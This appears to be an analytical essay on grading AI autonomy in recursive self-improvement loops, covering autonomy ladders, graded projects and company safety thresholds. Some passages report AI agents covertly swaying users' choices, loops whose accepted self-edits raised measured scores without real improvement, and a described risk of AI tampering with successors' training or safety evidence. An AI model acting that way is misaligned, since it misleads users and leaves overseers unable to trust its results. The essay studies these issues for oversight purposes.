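A search through 924 combinations of training settings, with no human approvals during the run, has a rate of 0 because limits that people set beforehand don't count as gates. A loop that chooses its own objective and rewrites its own tests also has a rate of 0, even though the two are near opposite ends of most autonomy scales.

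A gate also counts as human in R_H even if the AI has swayed the person's choice. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour. Measuring how far the agents swayed them would require knowing how often they would have chosen that option anyway.

The rate is more useful for tracking one loop over time. If a team keeps the same definitions and its R_H drops from 0.05 to 0.01, a smaller share of decisions now waits for a person, and someone should check which gates disappeared.

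### Why people still want a ladder

A profile is awkward to put into law because no legislator would write a separate rule for each of 128 combinations. With regulatory classes like those in the Huxiu commentary, a legislator can write "class 4 or above."

A law based on a profile could require outside tests for any loop in which AI both sets the evaluation and deploys the results. This one-sentence rule would cover 32 of the 128 combinations, whoever performs the other five functions. It would also address a specific danger, that an AI writes the test for its own work and then releases it. The drawback is that legislators would have to decide which combinations worry them, while a ladder lets them leave that decision to its designer.

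Ladders have a stronger advantage in comparisons, because a ladder can rank any two loops placed on it. With profiles, one loop is clearly more autonomous than another only if AI performs every function that it performs in the other loop and at least one more. Of the 8,128 possible pairs of different profiles, only 2,059, about a quarter, can be ranked this way. In the rest, AI performs at least one function in each loop that humans perform in the other. A ladder can rank such loops only if someone decides which functions matter more, and readers may never learn of that choice.

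It is easier to compare a loop with its own past than with another loop. If a company hands over functions to AI and takes none back, each new profile includes every function in the previous one, so the direction of change is clear without a scale of levels.

King argues that progress in AI science should be described with one autonomy framework, not several overlapping ones. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) also supports using a ladder, with three rungs (tool, analyst and scientist), because it places a system or a research roadmap milestone at a specific level, where people might otherwise make a blanket claim of autonomy. These are good reasons for a shared vocabulary, but a standard list of functions would also provide one. Still, three words are easier to agree on than a grid for a roadmap that many laboratories have to read.

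Anthropic's reports show how much a single trend can convey. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes public measures, including how much AI research and development AI performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company applied Epoch AI's ratings to about 15,000 tasks sampled from its records for July 2026. It grouped the tasks into 378 categories. Claude investigated how the company did each kind of work, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels. The share of work that Claude "leads", a rating of 4, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August.

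A reader can take in that change at once, which would be impossible with 378 separate grades. But such a share can also rise without AI taking over any more tasks. If AI leads 15 of 60 tasks, the share is 25%. If ten of the tasks that people led then become unnecessary, AI leads 15 of 50, or 30%.

### Keeping both

Some schemes publish a level and a breakdown together. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) gives each research system the highest level it has reached and separately records which stages of research it automates, such as generating ideas, analysis or writing. Readers can then see when a system with a high level covers only one stage. But this format can overstate the autonomy of a system that covers many stages, because a high level earned in running experiments also appears beside writing, where the system may need far more help. Giving each stage its own level, as *ZGCM-1* does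 with its uneven task ratings, avoids this problem.

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report Epoch AI's ratings for each category of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. They worry that an overall share can hide a closed loop. Suppose two companies each have four lines of research with ten tasks per line, and AI leads 25% of the tasks at each company. In one company, those ten tasks are scattered across all four lines, and people still lead most of the work in each. In the other, all ten belong to one line, so AI leads everything in it from choosing the experiments to judging the results, and only this company would have to report a flag.

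## What happens when real systems and projects are graded?

The developers of the ZGCM-1 language model graded their own project task by task. Nine core contributors each rated 11 kinds of development work by how much responsibility AI agents could take on, from L1 (people direct the work and AI helps with single steps) to L5 (AI also chooses research objectives). The team then agreed on one level for each task. *ZGCM-1* includes all 99 ratings, so readers can compare the individual ratings with the agreed levels.

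| Task | Team's level | Average | Individual ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimentation and monitoring | L4 | 4.0 | one L3, seven L4, one L5 |
| Deployment engineering | L4 | 3.8 | one L2, eight L4 |
| Operator design | L3 | 3.7 | three L3, six L4 |
| Model evaluation | L3 | 3.6 | one L1, one L3, seven L4 |
| Resource platform management | L3 | 3.6 | one L2, two L3, six L4 |
| Data acquisition | L3 | 3.2 | one L1, two L2, six L4 |
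| Synthetic data generation | L3 | 3.1 | eight L3, one L4 |
| Data cleaning | L3 | 2.6 | four L2, five L3 |
| Training and inference frameworks | L3 | 2.6 | four L2, five L3 |
| Learning algorithm design | L2 | 2.0 | two L1, five L2, two L3 |
| Model architecture design | L2 | 1.9 | two L1, six L2, one L3 |

(Operators are the low-level routines that carry out a model's calculations on its chips.)

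Agents got their highest grades for running things and their lowest for designing them. Only one of the 99 ratings was L5, and the team put no task above L4. The ratings average 3.1, but an overall grade of L3 would hide the two lowest-graded tasks, which probably matter most to anyone asking whether AI could design its own successor.

The contributors disagreed a good deal. Seven of them put model evaluation at L4, while contributor 5 put it at L1. Contributor 1, who gave the only L5, rated every task except operator design higher than contributor 5 did, and their averages across the 11 tasks were 3.7 and 2.2. Because contributors are identified only by number, readers can't tell whether these two worked with different agents or interpreted the rubric differently.

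For four tasks, the team settled on L3 although most contributors had chosen L4. For model evaluation, L3 fits the team's account of its work better. Researchers checked and approved each test question that AI had drafted, whereas under the rubric, L4 requires the AI to design and validate extra tests itself.

These grades are self-assessments by people who had helped build the workflow, so the raters could have overrated their agents, or underrated them on design work that they considered their own. They also judged how much responsibility agents "can assume", rather than recording who made each decision. The team calls the ratings contributor judgements, not standardized measurements, and warns that autonomy in a narrow subtask doesn't extend to the whole task. Small differences between the averages mean little because the step from L1 to L2 may not be as large as the step from L3 to L4.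 An outside grader with access to the agents' logs could check the more surprising ratings, starting with model evaluation.

### Grading papers instead of projects

Duan and colleagues used their ladder to grade 491 existing papers. According to The Rundown AI, they placed 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2, where AI carries out upgrades or works out its own fixes, and 5.9% at Level 5, where it can redesign the improvement process. The remaining 18.7% fell in between.

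The count is useful evidence about what researchers have chosen to study. It is much weaker evidence about the systems in use, because a prototype run once counts as much as a loop that a company runs every night, and a company's unpublished work isn't counted. The 29 papers at Level 5 also don't amount to 29 successes, because that level doesn't require the new process to be better, and sustained gains over successive generations of models remain an open problem.

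The result also depends on how the readers sorted the papers. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes a loop that improves the skills of embodied agents, such as robots, while the underlying model stays fixed. The paper places this loop at the first three of Duan and colleagues' levels and doesn't claim the fifth. If each paper gets only one level, the readers have to choose between the lowest and highest levels that such a loop covers. If a second group sorted the same 491 papers independently, the amount of disagreement would indicate how far to trust the percentages.

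They will also date quickly. Duan and colleagues posted their paper on 10 September 2026 and revised it five days later. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (October 2026) already cites newer theoretical work on recursive self-improvement.

Huxiu graded the whole field in November 2026 and concluded that most of the evidence was at L2, with some at L3. It uses a different ladder from the paper count, though the results sound similar. On Huxiu's ladder, L3 means that a model changes its own weights or training. Part of its evidence is a method called Self-Rewriting. A model with 27 billion parameters used it to edit its own weights, gained 6.6 percentage points on unfamiliar mathematics problems, and improved for eight rounds in a row. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse, which is a good reason to call the evidence for L3 partial.

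### A robot agent takes the test

Yang and Xu chose a level first, then designed an experiment to test whether a system met it. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, from November 2026, they tested a simulated robot arm on the top three levels of the robot ladder by Zhou and colleagues. L3 requires gains that carry over to new tasks, L4 requires such gains from a change to the improvement procedure, and L5 requires proof that the new procedure improves the robot more than the old one did.

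A language model controls the arm through nine simple tools for actions such as locating an object or closing the gripper. The model and the tools never change. The loop may edit only a short text of rules and facts that the model reads before it acts.

In each round, an AI proposer reads the records of failed tasks and writes a new version of this text. An automatic filter rejects rules that contain numbers or name particular tasks, and it drops any fact whose numbers don't match a measurement the robot made. The arm then attempts each of 24 validation tasks three times with the old text and three times with the new one, for 72 attempts per text. The loop keeps the new text if it produces at least three more passes than the old one without increasing the number of unsafe attempts, in which the arm or gripper touches the table.

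At first the test was too easy. With unlimited requests to the language model, the starting text was enough for 47 of 51 trial tasks, so Yang and Xu limited the agent to 14 requests per task, each of which can include several movements.

#### L3: gains on new tasks

For the main test, Yang and Xu used 33 tasks that required different sequences of skills from those in training, and ran each task three times. The robot passed 42 of these 99 attempts with the starting text, and between 60 and 84 with the texts from five improvement runs. In a second hidden set of 99 attempts, it passed 38 to 40 more with three of those texts than with the starting text.

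Repeating the tasks mattered because the results were noisy. When Yang and Xu ran the same starting text three times on 51 tasks, the outcomes of 20 tasks varied between runs, even though the total barely changed. The gains were still large enough to support L3.

The agent had mostly learned to use its requests more efficiently. It put the whole sequence of approaching, grasping, lifting and placing an object into a single request, instead of asking the model for one or two movements at a time. When Yang and Xu raised the limit to 20 requests, the advantage of three of the learned texts fell to between 15 and 21 passes. When they gave one of the texts to a different language model, that model passed 13 attempts, compared with 21 using the starting text. The robot ladder's criteria cover whether a gain carries over to other tasks but not to other models, so this failure doesn't affect the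 grade.

The grade also leaves out some of the human work. The first version of the improvement procedure produced no text worth keeping. Yang and Xu rewrote the procedure twice between runs, sometimes after seeing results from the hidden tasks. They don't count their own changes as self-improvement, and nobody edited anything during a run, so the L3 grade is correct under the ladder's rules. The best support for the grade comes from six later runs in which they did not change the procedure. Four produced better texts, and the other two kept the starting text.

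#### L4: a better way to improve

To test L4, Yang and Xu let the AI rewrite the proposer's instructions, which cover how to analyse failures and write rules. The first three rewrites did no better than the original. The AI had filled them with tips for operating this robot arm, such as how high to hover, instead of advice on learning from mistakes. Yang and Xu then filtered out any instructions that mentioned the robot's parts, tools or movements. On the second attempt, one rewrite did well enough for the loop to adopt it.

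They compared the old and new instructions in three fresh runs each, starting from the same text. The table gives the number of passes out of 99 for the text that each run produced.

| Instructions | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42 | 82 | 42 | 166 |
| Rewritten by the AI | 79 | 84 | 66 | 229 |

The new instructions' large apparent advantage comes largely from two runs with the original instructions that produced no acceptable change, so the robot kept its starting text. The six scores can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in three of those the second group totals at least 229. If the instructions made no difference, chance alone would therefore produce a lead at least this large 15% of the time.

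With three runs per method, even a perfect result, with every new score above every old one, would have had a 5% probability of arising by chance. The runs therefore could not have settled the question convincingly, and Yang and Xu call the L4 advantage unresolved.

#### L5: verified and safe

Before the comparison, Yang and Xu set two conditions for claiming L5. The new instructions had to do better than the old ones on both hidden sets of tasks, and the resulting texts could not cause more unsafe attempts. The new instructions met the first condition when Yang and Xu pooled the attempts, but failed the second because they led to two unsafe attempts and the old ones led to none.

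Two accidents under the new instructions are too few to show that these instructions are more dangerous than the original ones. With the original instructions, the robot also had fewer chances to hit the table, because it ran out of requests more often and so grasped fewer objects. "L5 not shown" therefore describes the current evidence, and a larger test might change it.

The accidents happened because the tools report the position of the gripper's tip, but part of one finger sits 12 millimetres lower, and the agent had no way to discover this. The filter made the problem harder to correct, since it accepts only facts that the tools have measured. Yang and Xu recommend putting a minimum clearance into the software that moves the arm, where the agent can't edit it, and then repeating the test.

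A real arm might also get a different grade. The simulated arm follows commands exactly, so it can carry out a long sequence without new observations. With a real arm, objects slip, and the observations that the agent learned to skip might be worth making. Zhou and colleagues point out that trial and error is also harder and riskier with physical robots, because somebody has to reset the equipment and a mistake can injure people.

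### Four systems, function by function

The robot agent's grades describe what changed and how good the evidence was. Grading by function instead makes it easier to compare the agent with three software systems: the Darwin Gödel Machine, its successor Hyperagents, and Weco's AIDE².

| Function | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | AIDE² | Robot agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | People: coding skill | People: skill at the chosen tasks | People: better results on AI research tasks for the same money | People: more tasks finished within 14 requests |
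| Defining the search space | People: the agent's code | People: the agent's code and its improvement procedure | People: the research agent's code | People: rules and facts, and later the proposer's instructions |
| Proposing variants | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Setting the evaluation | People: coding benchmarks | People: a fixed evaluator and task data | People: hidden scores on three kinds of task | People: separate task sets and a checker in the simulator |
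| Selecting variants | Fixed formula | Fixed rule in the main experiments | Fixed rule: keep the agent with the highest grade | Fixed rule: three more passes and no loss of safety |

If each entry were limited to "people", "AI" or "fixed rule", all four systems would have the same profile for these functions. Yet on the ladder of Duan and colleagues, Hyperagents fits Level 5 and AIDE² fits Level 2. They differ in what their search spaces contain, so a useful profile has to record whether the AI may change its own improvement procedure.

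In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues describe the fixed step that writes the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvement requests as a bottleneck, because the agent can't change it however good it becomes. That system could still get better at improving itself, but only if the skills needed to pass its tests were also the ones needed to edit its own code, which *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) calls a key assumption. The assumption is plausible for coding, since both tasks involve writing software, but an agent that got better at translating poetry wouldn't necessarily get better at rewriting itself.

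AIDE² complicates the selection row because it has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a task, such as training a model to score well on a given measure. It writes many candidate programs, chooses which to develop further and submits one. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code, and the new version replaces the old one only if it gets a higher grade.

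Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, define that grade as the average hidden score of the submitted programs:

g(a) = (1/T) × Σ r(x̂ₜ)

Here a is the research agent, T is the number of tasks, x̂ₜ is the program the agent submits for task t, and r is that program's score on data the agent never sees. All agents get the same dollar budget for a given task, so none can raise its grade by outspending the others.

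In the main run, the seven accepted rewrites, out of 99 proposals, raised the best grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The research agent that Weco's engineers had developed by hand scored 0.749. Two more runs produced two and four accepted rewrites. No person chose among the versions, but people had chosen the tasks, the budgets, the hidden scores and the rule.

The AI controls selection in the inner loop, because the code that decides which program to develop next is part of the research agent, and the outer agent rewrote that code repeatedly. A grader who asks only "who selects?" could therefore answer "AI" for the inner loop or "a fixed rule" for the outer loop. The outer loop is the relevant one for grading self-improvement, since its rule determines which version of the agent is kept.

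The entries marked "AI" in the proposing row involve different amounts of human work. The outer agent in AIDE² was the research agent that Weco's engineers had developed by hand. The robot's proposer followed instructions that Yang and Xu had written and revised. In the L4 test, the AI was allowed to rewrite those instructions.

### What companies report about the human part

Companies rarely describe their work by function. They most often report the share of code that AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on 22 April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. Engineers still had to approve the code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. Huxiu compares this figure with the share of Google's pull requests (packages of code changes that a developer or an agent submits for review) that involved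 very little human interaction, which was only 11.9%.

Both numbers can be right because one measures who wrote the code and the other measures how much people took part. Suppose Google made 100 changes of equal size, and AI wrote all the code in 75 of them and people wrote the rest. If engineers guided or corrected 63 of those 75 changes and had little involvement in the other 12, AI would have written 75% of the code, but only 12% of all the changes would have involved little human interaction.

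The units also differ. Pichai's figure is a share of code, while the other is a share of pull requests, so one very large AI-written change could noticeably raise the first and hardly affect the second. The smaller number also depends on how Google defines "very little" interaction.

Data from other companies suggest that AI-written code can require more human attention per change. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms, using differences in when the firms adopted AI coding tools. After firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. Agents raised productivity, but the extra review work kept some of the gain from reaching the firms' output. This doesn't establish what happened at Google, but it makes a large gap between how much code AI writes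 and how much work it does unsupervised less surprising.

Anthropic's figures have a similar gap. Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code but led 26% of research and development work. Der Spiegel reports that Anthropic's developers have to check AI-written code line by line because the AI too often invents something that doesn't work. It also reports one researcher's view that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve. In terms of the seven functions, AI does most of the writing for proposed variants, while people do much of the selection and choose where to look for improvements.

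AISI's November 2026 account similarly describes people setting research priorities and judging which results to pursue. They are more active during the work than people were in any of the four research systems, where they wrote the tests beforehand and then left the decisions to a rule. A small loop with a clear score can run for a week without people, but a company developing a general-purpose model has many results that no single score can rank.

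*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) recounts a Financial Times interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, credited recursive self-improvement for much of the recent progress of its Gemini 4 models. AI systems help researchers design architectures, adjust settings, generate training data and debug the next models. He said that people would keep oversight, and he did not claim that the process ran by itself.

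"Help" could describe almost any grade on the *ZGCM-1* rubric. An agent that suggests a change to a model's architecture is at L1 for that task, and one that designs, trains and compares architectures within a budget is at L4. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports more specifically that AI agents control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models. Pistillo and colleagues proposed tracking this kind of control. To grade it, an outsider would need to know how large that part is, and whether the agents choose the experiments or only schedule those requested by researchers.

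## Does a higher level mean faster or riskier improvement?

Even if AI agents control part of the computing power behind the next Gemini models, those models won't necessarily be better or arrive sooner. Three claims need separate evidence: that AI controls an improvement loop, that the loop produces better systems, and that its gains make later gains come faster.

Suppose an AI tries to improve a tax assistant for three months without human involvement. If the assistant answers 60% of questions correctly at both the start and the end, the AI controlled the loop but improved nothing. If the monthly scores are 60, 63, 66 and 69%, the assistant improved at a steady pace. If they are 60, 62, 66 and 74%, progress sped up, but the AI didn't necessarily get better at improving the assistant, because the company may have doubled the loop's computing budget every month.

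Most autonomy levels cover only the claim about control. *ZGCM-1* states that its levels describe autonomy, not productivity gains or output quality. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, similarly argues that a larger role for AI doesn't demonstrate recursive self-improvement, whose defining feature is that improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. This criterion also helps draw the line Jackson wants between routine development and recursive self-improvement, since a company could hand over a great deal of routine work without meeting it.

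### Structural and effective Level 5

Duan and colleagues make this distinction at the top of their scale by separating "structural L5" from "effective L5", as Chien-Ping Lu explains in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*. A loop reaches structural L5 when the AI changes the improvement procedure and later rounds inherit and use the change. Effective L5 also requires the successors to be better when assessed independently under comparable budgets.

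The simulated robot arm in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* fits the structural definition of L5, because later runs used instructions the AI had rewritten. It doesn't establish effective L5, because those instructions could easily have performed better by luck. So the 5.9% of papers that Duan and colleagues placed at Level 5 can't be taken as the share that achieved faster improvement.

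On the evidence ladder in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a physical robot whose technicians reset the equipment after every attempt can rank above a simulated robot that runs unattended, if the physical robot has stronger evidence of recursive gain.

### The same permissions at very different speeds

Lu's October 2026 paper, *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, states that "an autonomy level does not determine k". It would be natural to read k as a rate of improvement, but it describes how a system checks solutions. Specifically, k is the number of alternating steps of proposal and challenge in the check:

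- At k = 1, it is enough that some proposal, such as a code patch, passes.
- At k = 2, some proposal must survive every permitted challenge.
- At k = 3, some proposal must have a valid reply to every permitted challenge.

An AI that redesigns its whole improvement process could still use the simplest kind of check, and a loop that people direct closely could use a more demanding one. Lu adds that the paper's theoretical results do not limit how fast improvement can go in practice, so they do not settle how fast a Level 5 loop would improve.

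A small experiment in the same paper bears on speed more directly. Lu had a search program repair tiny programs that turn eight yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output, using seven operators that can each be AND, OR or XOR. One search method tried the repairs in a fixed order. The other used feedback from the checker, which returned an input that the failed repair got wrong, and skipped every candidate that would make the same mistake.

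| What the search may change | Functions it can produce | Average tests, fixed order | Average tests, learning from failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of the seven operators | 81 | 41 | 5.6 |
| All seven operators | 2,187 | 1,094 | 10.4 |

With all seven operators open to change, the method that learned from failures needed about a hundredth as many tests as the other method. Both had the same permissions, so they would get the same grade on a scale of revision authority like Tan's. Wider permissions let the search repair many more functions, but each repair took more tests on average. The experiment used no language model, and the test counts exclude the work of ruling out candidates, so the results are weak evidence of how much time a company would save. They do show that speed can change while permissions stay the same, and that wider permissions can come with slower repairs.

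In an example from Lu's other paper, a program learns a hidden rule by asking a teacher yes-or-no questions, and it can revise how it chooses them. Lu changed which inputs were common partway through, then measured the share of the likely inputs each version had settled, averaged over the period before it had learned the whole rule. The self-revising version averaged 49.7%, against 9.4% for a version that kept its old method. But a simple fixed method, which always picked the question that settled the most cases in the current sample, averaged 53.2% and took about a ninth of the computing time.

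Self-revision worked much better than doing nothing, but not as well as a good rule written by a person. Before the change in inputs, the program had accepted edits to itself that raised its measured score without improving its true coverage, so counting accepted edits would have overstated its progress.

### What researchers report about their loops

For *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng read 114 studies in full to check how often researchers test their claims about such loops. In 90 of those studies, the researchers described their own systems as recursive self-improvement.

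| Evidence | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Some test of the final system beyond the development tasks | 90% of 90 |
| A test on tasks that played no part in selecting changes | 60% of 90 |
| Independent tests of two or more reruns of the whole loop | 22% of 90 |
| A comparison of the earlier and later improvement procedures, with the same starting point and budget | 4 of the 26 that claimed a better procedure |

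The last row is the evidence that matters most for recursive gain. Chen, Zhu and Zheng call this comparison a "swap test", and Zhou and colleagues require essentially the same thing for L5 on the robot ladder. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better procedure, 23 reported a related comparison, but most of these could not isolate the procedure's contribution.

For example, a researcher might run one loop that can rewrite its improvement procedure and another that can't. If the first loop ends up with a better coding agent, the freedom to rewrite the procedure probably helped over the whole run. But by the last round the two loops have different coding agents, so a large gain in that round might come from the better agent rather than a better procedure. A swap test gives both procedures the same agent to improve.

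To claim that gains compound, researchers would have to repeat the swap test over several generations, find an advantage that grows each time and report the total cost. They would also need to compare the loop with a simpler use of the same computing power, such as generating many variants from the original agent and keeping the best.

The audit also cites loops that kept accepting changes without getting better at the intended task. In one, a model judged its own answers and accepted more and more of them, while its accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. In another, a robot's new skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed the task they were for. AI could fully control loops like these and still achieve nothing useful.

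When a paper lacks the comparison, readers can't tell whether its loop accelerated. The percentages also depend on how the coders interpreted each paper. In a random sample that a person coded independently, 45% of the self-described recursive studies used tasks that had played no part in selection, and 14% tested two or more reruns. Both figures are lower than in the full set, but in both sets far fewer studies tested reruns than used such tasks.

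### What the company thresholds measure

The largest AI companies have thresholds for automated AI research in their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) define these thresholds in some detail, and The Rundown AI summarizes the one in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Company | What would meet the threshold | What it measures |
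|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Usefulness |
| OpenAI, Critical | A research agent that outperforms human scientists | Capability |
| OpenAI, Critical (alternative) | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Speed |
| Anthropic | Models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Capability and cost |
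| Anthropic (alternative) | Twice the normal rate of progress, plausibly because of automated research | Speed |
| Google DeepMind | Full automation of a Google team that works on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost | Capability and cost |

None of these depends on who selects variants. OpenAI could reach High with every researcher still directing their own project, since the threshold describes an assistant. OpenAI equates Critical with "fully automated AI R&D", but the speed indicator would count even if engineers approved every change. Anthropic's replacement test is whether its models *could* do the work of its research staff, so the company could meet it without replacing anybody.

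OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used to group self-improvement and long-range autonomy under the heading "Model Autonomy". In the 2025 version, OpenAI split that category, partly because the two need different tests. It made self-improvement a risk it tracks closely and left long-range autonomy for further research.

Anthropic's speed test is stricter than it may sound. Doubling the rate of progress means achieving in one year what would otherwise take two. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, together they give a 9-fold improvement (3 × 3). Two such years give an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so a company at double speed would have to improve about 81-fold in a single year, not 18-fold. Anthropic updated the policy to clarify this because readers could have taken "doubling the rate of progress" to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Doubling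 productivity doesn't necessarily double progress, which also depends on things like computing power.

Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen under those conditions over at least three generations of models. More staff or computing power could also speed up development, so it must be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling.

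*Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI's Critical indicators are too permissive and can't be measured. For example, a model that already outperforms the best human researchers comes too late to serve as an early warning. The essay proposes halting development when a model's "time horizon" reaches two months. METR defines this horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes with 50% success. This threshold would be easier to check, but it still measures capability and doesn't establish who controls the research.

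OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits would apply to the gap in ability, not to how people and AI divide research work.

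### Acceleration while people direct the work

Anthropic's experience in late 2026 shows that a company can report meeting one of these thresholds long before AI runs its research alone. METR examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

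Five days after METR published this, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because the doubling counts whether observed or expected.

Even in the 26% of research and development work that Claude led in August, a person supervised and approved the results. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic described three possible futures for AI development. In the one it considered most likely, software engineering keeps getting faster while people remain in control of model research.

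This evidence distinguishes acceleration from autonomy more clearly than it establishes the exact size of the acceleration. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, while Anthropic's threshold refers to capabilities overall. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

### When control does affect speed and risk

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a reason to care about autonomy anyway. It suggests that recursive improvement could make the transition from AI that matches people to AI that far surpasses them "explosive", particularly if systems can improve themselves fully autonomously across a wide range of capabilities. Part of the reasoning is that human decisions limit how fast research can go. If they take two days of a ten-day research cycle, making everything else ten times faster shortens the cycle to 2.8 days,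 and no further speed-up of the other work can bring it below two.

Removing people would then make a large difference, but only because the rest of the work had already become fast. If each training run in a loop takes three months, removing a two-day approval would barely speed it up. The range of capabilities being improved also matters. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for two weeks without human decisions, but it improved only a coding agent's harness.

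Risk also depends on more than the level of autonomy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the danger that AI systems inside a company could manipulate how their successors are trained, or tamper with the evidence about whether those successors are safe. This requires some ability to act autonomously, but the systems must also be heavily relied on, have access to sensitive assets and have some skill at deception. An agent that only helps engineers could meet all these conditions if they give it broad access and rarely check its work. A loop that redesigns itself inside a sealed sandbox might have far less opportunity to cause harm.

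A faster loop can also let more bad changes through. Lu gives the example of a faulty variant with a 25% chance of passing a noisy test. If it gets three independent tries and needs to pass only once, its chance of acceptance rises to 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. An engineer who keeps rerunning a failed test creates this problem just as an unattended agent does. Requiring two passes in three tries would instead reduce the chance to about 16%.

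### What a level could add to a threshold

The strongest argument for adding autonomy levels to company policies is that they could give earlier warning. OpenAI's speed indicator requires several months of sustained acceleration, whereas a company can record that an AI has gained permission to change its own tests on the day it happens. Once the AI has that permission, later measurements of its progress should also be trusted less.

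A level could also draw attention to how much human control remains when a company crosses a speed threshold. The Rundown AI argues that laboratories need clear answers about which changes a system can make, who checks them and who can block a release. These are good questions, but a single level is a poor way to answer them. Even Level 5 on Duan and colleagues' ladder doesn't specify who can block a release.

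The level also stays the same when human control becomes less effective. OpenAI illustrates its speed indicator with a generation of models that takes four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. Suppose a safety review takes six weeks. Reviewers would finish well before the next model is ready at the 2024 pace, but two weeks after it is ready at the faster pace. The same people can veto a release in both cases, so a scale based on who approves releases would grade both the same.

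For these reasons, a level adds little to a threshold based on speed, cost or the ability to replace researchers. A company that has doubled its rate of progress faces much the same problem whether its loop is at Level 2 or Level 5. It would learn more from a dated list of the decisions AI may make without approval, and the time reviewers need to stop a bad one, than from the level.
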